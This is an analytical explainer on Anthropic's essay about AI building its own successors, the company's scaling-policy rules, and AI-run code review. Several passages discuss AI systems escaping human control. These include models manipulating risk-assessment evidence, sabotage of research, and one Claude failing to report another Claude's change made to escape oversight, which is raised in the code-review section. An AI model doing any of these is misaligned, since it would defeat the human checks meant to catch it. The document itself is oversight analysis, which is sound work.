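# Oversight and control in Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement

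## What the essay is and the terms it uses

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is an essay about AI systems taking over the work of developing AI, and what happens to human control if they take over all of it. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a system able to build its own successor without people might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI. Securing such systems, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour would then matter much more. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of a slowdown, with rival developers able to verify one another's compliance, but they do not propose that Anthropic stop on its own.

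Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the essay on its website on 4 June 2026. It came from the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company. The Institute combines three existing teams: one that stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks AI's effect on jobs and the economy. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads it. The Institute's stated goal is to tell the public what the company learns while building its models, including things only a developer can know.

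On 7 May, four weeks before the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the Institute. In it, the company promised more detail on how far AI tools had sped up its own work and asked how people could exercise "meaningful visibility into and control over" AI systems that develop and improve themselves. Favaro and Clark provide the promised detail but leave the question about control largely open.

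Most of the essay's evidence is internal to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 research papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the essay's terms but decline to treat the essay as evidence. They add that outsiders can see only what frontier labs choose to publish about their work in this area.

### Recursive self-improvement, and two things that are not it

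Recursive self-improvement means an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, with the successor able to do the same. A model that trained one better model would not meet this definition if the better model needed people for the next step. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark says more plainly that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement."

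The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The loop Favaro and Clark describe can begin with a less capable system than Good's, since the system only has to be capable enough at developing AI.

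Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a report on the Institute's agenda, uses "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely, for any AI contribution to speeding up AI research, and says Anthropic was already seeing early signs of that. It also gives Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, which had not yet happened. A reader who confuses the two will think either that AI models already fully train their own successors or that Clark was only forecasting the speedup Anthropic was already seeing.

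It helps to keep three situations apart.

When **AI helps people write code**, a programmer decides what to build, asks a model for a function or a file, reads the result and uses it. Without the model, the programmer would build the same project more slowly.

In **AI-assisted acceleration**, progress speeds up because AI does much of the research while people still set directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark describe an example from April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own through software tools) the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ranged from the weak supervisor's performance alone (0%) to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative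 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

When an **AI builds its successor alone**, nobody picks the problem or writes the rubric. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by who validates an improvement. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a "human on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a "closed loop", the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the research they surveyed still has a person on the loop. They see the greatest danger in closed loops where the system can also rewrite its standard for what counts as better.

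Favaro and Clark lay out the history of AI development at Anthropic in five stages, which line up with these situations fairly well.

| Stage | Dates in the essay | Who does the work | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the first Claude | 2021–2023 | People write all the code and documents | No AI involvement |
| Chatbots | 2023–2025 | People copy short snippets out of a chatbot | AI helping people write code |
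| Coding agents | 2025–2026 | Agents write and edit code, sometimes entire files | AI helping people write code |
| Autonomous agents | "Today" | Agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents | AI-assisted acceleration |
| Closing the loop | "20XX?" | Agents build and train models themselves | Recursive self-improvement |

The step from autonomous agents to closing the loop is by far the longest. A company could automate nearly all of its research and still not have closed the loop, if a few people still chose the problems.

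### Alignment, oversight and control

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model that was at the frontier a year ago usually no longer is.

Alignment is how far a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They note that, depending on the context, the humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society at large, and these groups do not always want the same thing.

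Human oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems are doing, understand it, and correct or stop it. It depends on people and institutions as much as on models. With good oversight, somebody will probably catch a badly aligned model, but if oversight is poor, nobody can know that a well-aligned model is doing no harm, even when that is true. Anthropic already had its own rules on such matters, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do.

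Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". They separately list a "passive" form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. This form can occur without a model misbehaving, and it could develop during AI-assisted acceleration, while people are still nominally in charge. That is one reason loss of control is a concern even before the loop closes.

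### The headline figures

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of the coding agent Claude Code. Company leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged into production, and Favaro and Clark think it is conservative because some of the remaining code is also machine-generated.

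The share of lines of code does not measure the share of the thinking, and the productivity figures are less certain. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Favaro and Clark give the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, and these differ because output had already begun to climb in 2025. They call the multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the real effect was somewhat lower, and cite evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

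Anthropic repeats one test with every model release, which allows a cleaner comparison. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so the result doesn't imply a 52-fold gain in training real models. It does show a large change in under a year on one fixed task, with a goal that people had set in advance.

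The most prominent outside figure is the length of tasks that models can complete, which Favaro and Clark say has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take twelve hours. That last increase is three doublings in a year, which matches the four-month pace.

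These numbers come from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Favaro and Clark write of tasks that models can "reliably complete" and disclose only in a footnote that this means a 50% success rate. They add that the trend looks the same at 80%.

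They also write that Mythos Preview could "work for" at least 16 hours, an interpretation METR expressly rules out. The horizon measures how hard a task is in human hours, not how long a model runs unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to an engineer who knows the code, and the tasks are tidier than most real work. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it lacked tasks long enough to test the newest models properly.

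Favaro and Clark wrote in June that if the trend held, AI could be able to do tasks before the end of the year that take a skilled person days, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

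None of this amounts to recursive self-improvement, as Favaro and Clark acknowledge: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." They say Claude still lacked judgement in choosing goals. They add that full recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### Three futures

The essay says what comes next depends on whether the trend continues and, if it does, on what people choose to do. It outlines three possibilities.

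In one future, the trend stalls and the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves. This might happen because more computing power and data can't produce the judgement of a great researcher, or because of limits on chips or electricity or a shock to their supply. Society would still change a good deal as existing models spread, but governments would have the most time to adapt. Favaro and Clark include this future for completeness but think it unlikely, because no capability they can measure has begun to level off. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR points out that fitting an S-curve to the early part alone gives very different answers about where it will flatten.

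In another scenario, efficiency gains compound while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. AI does most of the development work, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The same gains could be used for mass surveillance and for manipulation tailored to each person. Work would pile up wherever people remained the bottleneck, as it already had in Anthropic's code review. Favaro and Clark think this scenario is the most likely on their evidence.

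In the last scenario, AI systems build their own successors. The pace of progress would then depend on the availability of computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. People would mostly shift to overseeing and verifying what Favaro and Clark call a "virtual lab" run by AI. Favaro and Clark say they are least certain how alignment would turn out in this scenario, and they give the scenario neither a date nor a probability. The scenario they consider most likely could still lead to this one. A company might spend a few years compounding its gains with people in charge and then hand over the last decisions to AI as well. Clark's forecast from May, which runs to the end of 2028, allows about enough time for that.

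## Anthropic's rules before the essay, 2023 to May 2026

Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for dangerous models, in September 2023, almost three years before Favaro and Clark published their essay. By the end of May 2026, the policy was in its eighth version. It is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it. The company's promises about what it will do if its models become able to do AI research have changed a great deal from one version to the next.

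### If-then promises, 2023 to 2025

The 2023 policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would put a matching set of safeguards in place, or pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained, when announcing the third version of the policy, that it was hard to specify the right protections for models several generations away.

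The first version had no threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself going without help. A year later Anthropic decided that early forms of this ability did not call for level 3 safeguards, and it demoted the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

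Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, introduced a separate threshold for AI research. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross it if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used for AI with gains in how efficiently developers use it.

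Crossing the threshold would require at least the level 3 security standard, which was meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but not state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic expected to need stronger security, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. It also expected to need an "affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, which meant arguing that it had the risk under control.

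Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. For AI research, it could use an easier test, which counted a model as too weak to be an AI researcher if it could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The test was no longer useful by early 2026, when Claude's time horizon on METR's measure was already past that range.

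In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to automate entry-level research, and AI R&D-5 was dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out that level was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, although the policy did not yet require one.

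### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped AI R&D-4. The single remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously used this wording to define AI R&D-5. So the company removed the lower threshold, which it could barely rule out any more, along with the promise of an affirmative case, and kept the higher threshold.

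Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

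Anthropic also gave reasons from experience. Capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available by the time a slower laboratory study finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the protections that higher levels seemed to require were also more than any one company could achieve alone. RAND, a US research organisation, had described the top level on its scale of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

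The new policy therefore has two lists. One contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its competitors do, such as its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will promote but cannot promise to follow alone. At the automated research threshold, the second list is much more demanding than the first. It calls on a developer to make a strong argument that:

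- nobody, including teams backed by leading states, will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights;
- malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, will not become significantly more able to do so either;
- its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic attached a warning to the last of these. By that point, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the assessors would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence. This is one of the few places where the policy directly addresses the essay's central problem.

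### The Roadmap

To replace some of the pressure that the old promises had put on its staff, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to water a goal down just because it is failing to meet it. A month before the essay, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) had these goals:

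| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Publish proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 |
| Security | Explore extreme protections in "moonshot" projects | September 2026 |
| Alignment | Check training data and model behaviour against Claude's constitution, the document setting out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave | 1 October 2026 |
| Misuse | Find ways around Anthropic's own safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 |
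| Misuse | Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| All areas | Record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for problems | 1 January 2027 |
| Security | Complete most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

The goal of recording all critical development work, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", matters most for human oversight. The records would cover the behaviour of both AI systems and employees. Anthropic would use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or tampering with training, so the people in charge would depend on one set of models for information about another.

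Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". Most of the goals, though not the main security overhaul, are due before then.

The Roadmap had a mixed record in its first three months. Anthropic started its moonshot projects on time and finished an internal study of how long to keep customers' data. It then decided against setting a follow-up goal on data, saying other internal processes would advance the work. It also postponed the first phase of a project on working under extreme security from 15 May to 30 September, to concentrate on more ordinary improvements. These decisions are defensible, and Anthropic published them, but they also show how easily a date can move when nothing depends on it. The later entries in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) include an alignment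 goal that the company retired in October.

### Risk Reports and outside review

The other new instrument was the Risk Report, a public assessment that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Anthropic already published a system card with each new model, which covered its abilities and test results. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also judge the overall danger, including whether its models have crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the risk. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released, as well as internal models that pose significant additional risks. Any internal model doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is included automatically. This improves oversight because a model could speed up AI research for months before the public sees it.

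The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who administers the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some board members, must also approve the report.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside safety researcher could not properly judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. Once a review begins, though, the reviewers are in a fairly strong position because they cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete version of the report, and they can publish their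 criticisms as long as they leave out confidential details.

Anthropic amended the policy three times before the essay. Version 3.1, in April, rewrote the automated research threshold and made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. This amendment helped outside scrutiny the most, because a review no longer depended on management alone. Version 3.3, in May, mostly concerned chemical and biological weapons.

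### The charge of broken promises

The rewrite drew immediate criticism. Anthropic had introduced the 2024 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It kept this wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force until the rewrite, but removed it from version 3.0. Many people had understood the wording as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever competitors did.

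Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. In his view, Anthropic promised to make a good argument for safety but decided for itself what counted as one. He saw some value in the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the required approvals from the board and the Trust, but doubted that the commitments matched the risks of powerful AI, especially those of automated research.

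Anthropic's defenders can point out that the old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version added a much broader exception, which applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, acknowledged in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was committing itself in a way it could not later undo.

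By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before the company had to choose, for any model, whether to keep or break it. I think that answers the charge that Anthropic broke the promise, but the complaint that it let people mistake a conditional promise for a firm one still seems fair.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They had never thought a pause very likely. They still worry that Anthropic grades its own work and that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their rules. They also think a company that blames a collective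 action problem should push harder for regulation.

### The acceleration threshold

The wording in force when the essay appeared dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Meeting either of two conditions is enough to reach the threshold.

Anthropic determines that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as "within a factor of 5".

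**Doubling the pace of progress.** Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

The second route is the acceleration threshold. A company can cross it without recursive self-improvement.

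Readers of version 3.0 had asked whether doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. Anthropic said it would not, and gave an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and also become three times as efficient at using it. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years compound to an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace of progress means achieving that gain in one year.

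If AI doubles the researchers' output, the supply of computing power still grows threefold, because it depends on chips and money. Only the efficiency gains come faster, and perhaps less than twice as fast, since some of the extra work will go into less promising ideas or wait for computing time. The table extends Anthropic's example to show the effect.

| What happens in the year | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Effective scaleup | Normal years of progress |
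|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Output doubles, efficiency improves 1.5 times as fast | 3× | 5.2× | 15.6× | 1.25 |
| Output doubles, efficiency improves twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Efficiency improves three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Even if all the extra output turned into faster efficiency gains, doubling output would give only a year and a half of progress. Researchers would have to triple their output to reach the threshold.

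This makes the essay's productivity figures hard to interpret. If the fourfold gain in output from the March staff poll made efficiency improve four times as fast, Anthropic would be making 2.5 years of progress in one year, well past the threshold. If each doubling of output sped up the efficiency gains only 1.5 times, it would be making about 1.6 years of progress and would fall short. The poll doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

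The April wording was also difficult to apply because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, and AI kept it steady, AI would have doubled the rate even though progress had not sped up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, after the essay, addressed this case. To meet the threshold, progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

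The words "observes or expects" let Anthropic declare the threshold met before the doubling shows up in its models. It did so in November 2026, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that models covered by the August report had already met the threshold.

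### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold neither triggers a pause nor limits how Anthropic may use the model in its own research. The policy lists things Anthropic "will" do at this point, including the moonshot security projects, the "eyes on everything" records and Risk Reports with outside review. But a footnote describes that list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and the Roadmap. Most of the items are therefore Roadmap goals, which are not binding, and the outside review is compulsory only if the public report is heavily redacted.

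Anthropic's firmest duties depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must delay development and deployment until it can make that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same strong argument, Anthropic must match their safeguards and delay until it does.

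The policy does not oblige Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. It also does not oblige Anthropic to delay when the company can't tell what its competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing when the policy doesn't require a delay, but the decision would be its own.

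Anthropic's next Risk Report would still have to discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry, and why it thinks going ahead is justified. Williams and Freund doubt that this disclosure would be as effective as a pause, which would have shown governments and competitors that Anthropic was willing to give something up because of its concerns.

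### METR's review of the February Risk Report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report along with the rewrite. In the section on automated research, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. Its models did not yet require outside review, but Anthropic was piloting the process, and in May 2026 METR published a review of that section. METR read the argument and some material that Anthropic had not made public.

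METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small sample.

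METR's other main objection was to the argument itself, which didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate it fully. This is a serious gap, since evidence that a model cannot replace Anthropic's researchers doesn't rule out that it could help them enough to double the pace of progress.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had come in since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. The lack of public reports is rather weak evidence, because the model is used inside AI companies, where outsiders might not hear about such automation. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers and asked Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning of acceleration.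 It also prepared an updated review to go with the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

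## The essay on the limits of human review

METR had objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could replace the researchers. Favaro and Clark place Anthropic in roughly that position in June 2026, with people still in charge but doing less and less of the work themselves. They expect the human role to keep narrowing, and they think how fast people can check the work could eventually limit how fast AI develops.

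Favaro and Clark illustrate the narrowing with the tasks Anthropic gives its own staff. A new employee gets a fully specified job, such as repairing an export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should work on. According to Favaro and Clark, Claude can now often find its own method once a person has set the goal. They write that it matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still lacks their judgement in choosing goals.

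The essay predicts that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. Many Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the essay, though not everyone agreed. By the essay's account, Anthropic had nearly reached that point. Research would follow the same path. Once Claude can run the experiments, people would be left to decide which ones are worth running, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

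One objection is that these remaining decisions matter most. Favaro and Clark reply that big ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's frontier models, arrive years apart. They say most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. They add that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, each person could steer far more work. This is a good answer on the speed of research, but steering more work makes oversight harder, because a person who steers ten times as much has a tenth of the time to look at each piece.

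### Why review limits the pace

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. In computing this is Amdahl's law, and Favaro and Clark apply it to organisations. If review takes a share *r* of the time and stays as slow as before, while everything else becomes *k* times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and people spend 20 of them on review. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 8 hours and the whole project takes 28, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the other work took no time, the 20 hours of review would limit the speedup to five times.

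| What changes | Review | Everything else | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 hours | 80 hours | 100 hours | 1× |
| Other work becomes 10 times faster | 20 hours | 8 hours | 28 hours | 3.6× |
| Other work becomes 20 times faster | 20 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours | 4.2× |
| Other work becomes 10 times faster and people halve their review | 10 hours | 8 hours | 18 hours | 5.6× |
| AI also does the review, 10 times faster | 2 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 10× |

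In the second row, review has grown from a fifth of the work to 71% of it. At that point, halving the review saves more time than using a model that works twice as fast, and handing the review to AI removes the fivefold limit on the overall speedup. A company can end up reviewing less without anyone being careless, because cutting review is the change that now saves the most time, and a company that refuses to make it will fall behind one that does.

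Anthropic had already run into this limit in code review, and its staff were also coming up with far more ideas and tools than they could pursue. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years, mostly because fixing other people's bugs means learning a lot of unfamiliar code. An engineer trying to understand every fix that well would have lost much of the time saved.

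### How Anthropic changed its code review

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", a proposal that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the codebase. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), reviewers were skimming many pull requests that needed a careful read. The company had begun having a team of Claude agents review nearly every one. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes.

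After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the change's author said they would not have caught it. At this stage the agents could comment on changes, but approval was "still a human call".

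By October, the team that builds Claude Code had gone further, moving "most of the reading to machines" (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). The team now aims for the least human review time that doesn't cause more failures. It wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be whoever wrote the change, in which case nobody else reviews it.

A code change first goes through automated tests, and a second agent reads it without having seen the first agent's work. More agents then look for bugs and vote on each finding, and a separate review checks for security problems. A classifier rates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's staff then use the new version before the public gets it, and the team can quickly undo a change that goes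 wrong.

The volume of code changes explains much of this. In Anthropic's main shared codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes each, reading September's changes would take a person 5,000 hours a day, a full day's work for more than 600 people. Anthropic could hardly have kept its old standard of human review without writing much less code.

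In November, Anthropic began offering customers a similar arrangement. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports that Claude Ship lets agents review changes, fix problems and even approve changes, and that Anthropic warned the service might miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Approval had been a human decision about eight months earlier, but with Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, customers now write a policy that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of their code and where Claude may approve.

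### When Claude checks Claude's work

The essay's main evidence for the automated reviewer is a test on past failures. Anthropic looked at the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that a Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. That is a real gain, because very good engineers had missed all of these bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users.

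The test is weaker evidence of how well Claude can oversee code that Claude wrote. Favaro and Clark present the bugs as mistakes that Anthropic's engineers had missed, so Claude was largely checking people's work. When the same model family writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the same mistakes the author did. If two reviewers each catch a third of serious bugs and their blind spots are unrelated, 44% of the bugs get past both (2/3 × 2/3). If their blind spots are identical, 67% do, because the second reviewer adds nothing. Giving the reviewing agent a fresh start, as the Claude Code team does, helps when the first agent has reasoned its way into a mistake, but much less when the mistake comes from training that both agents share.

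The bugs in the test had also all caused incidents that somebody noticed, but an error in the code that trains or evaluates a model might only make the results slightly wrong. And a test on honest mistakes can't show whether Claude would report a change that another Claude had made to escape human control. This limitation matters more if misaligned aims can pass from one model to the next.

The software developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, calls the Claude Code team's process a good one but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. In the developer's own logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's projects, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, so the count doesn't show how much a different model adds. It does suggest that a single review by Claude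 can miss many serious bugs.

Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether coding sessions succeeded, meaning that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Favaro and Clark add that staff were correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less often. Claude almost certainly improved, but these numbers would also improve if staff checked its work less closely, because they would miss errors they might otherwise have corrected. Having people grade a random sample of sessions, without seeing Claude's verdicts, would help separate the two explanations.

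The best evidence for the new process is Wang's report that, after Anthropic adopted more of it, the number of changes to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. On those figures, the total number of reversals stayed roughly level, which is a good result for a product. However, part of the fall could come from agents making many small, safe changes, and a team only reverses a change once someone has found fault with it. Reversals are therefore a better measure for Claude Code, whose many users will complain if it breaks, than for safety tests, where no users would report a subtle flaw.

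### Can Claude choose the next step?

If people are to keep making the decisions about direction, it matters how quickly Claude is catching up on those too. Favaro and Clark report an experiment on this, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

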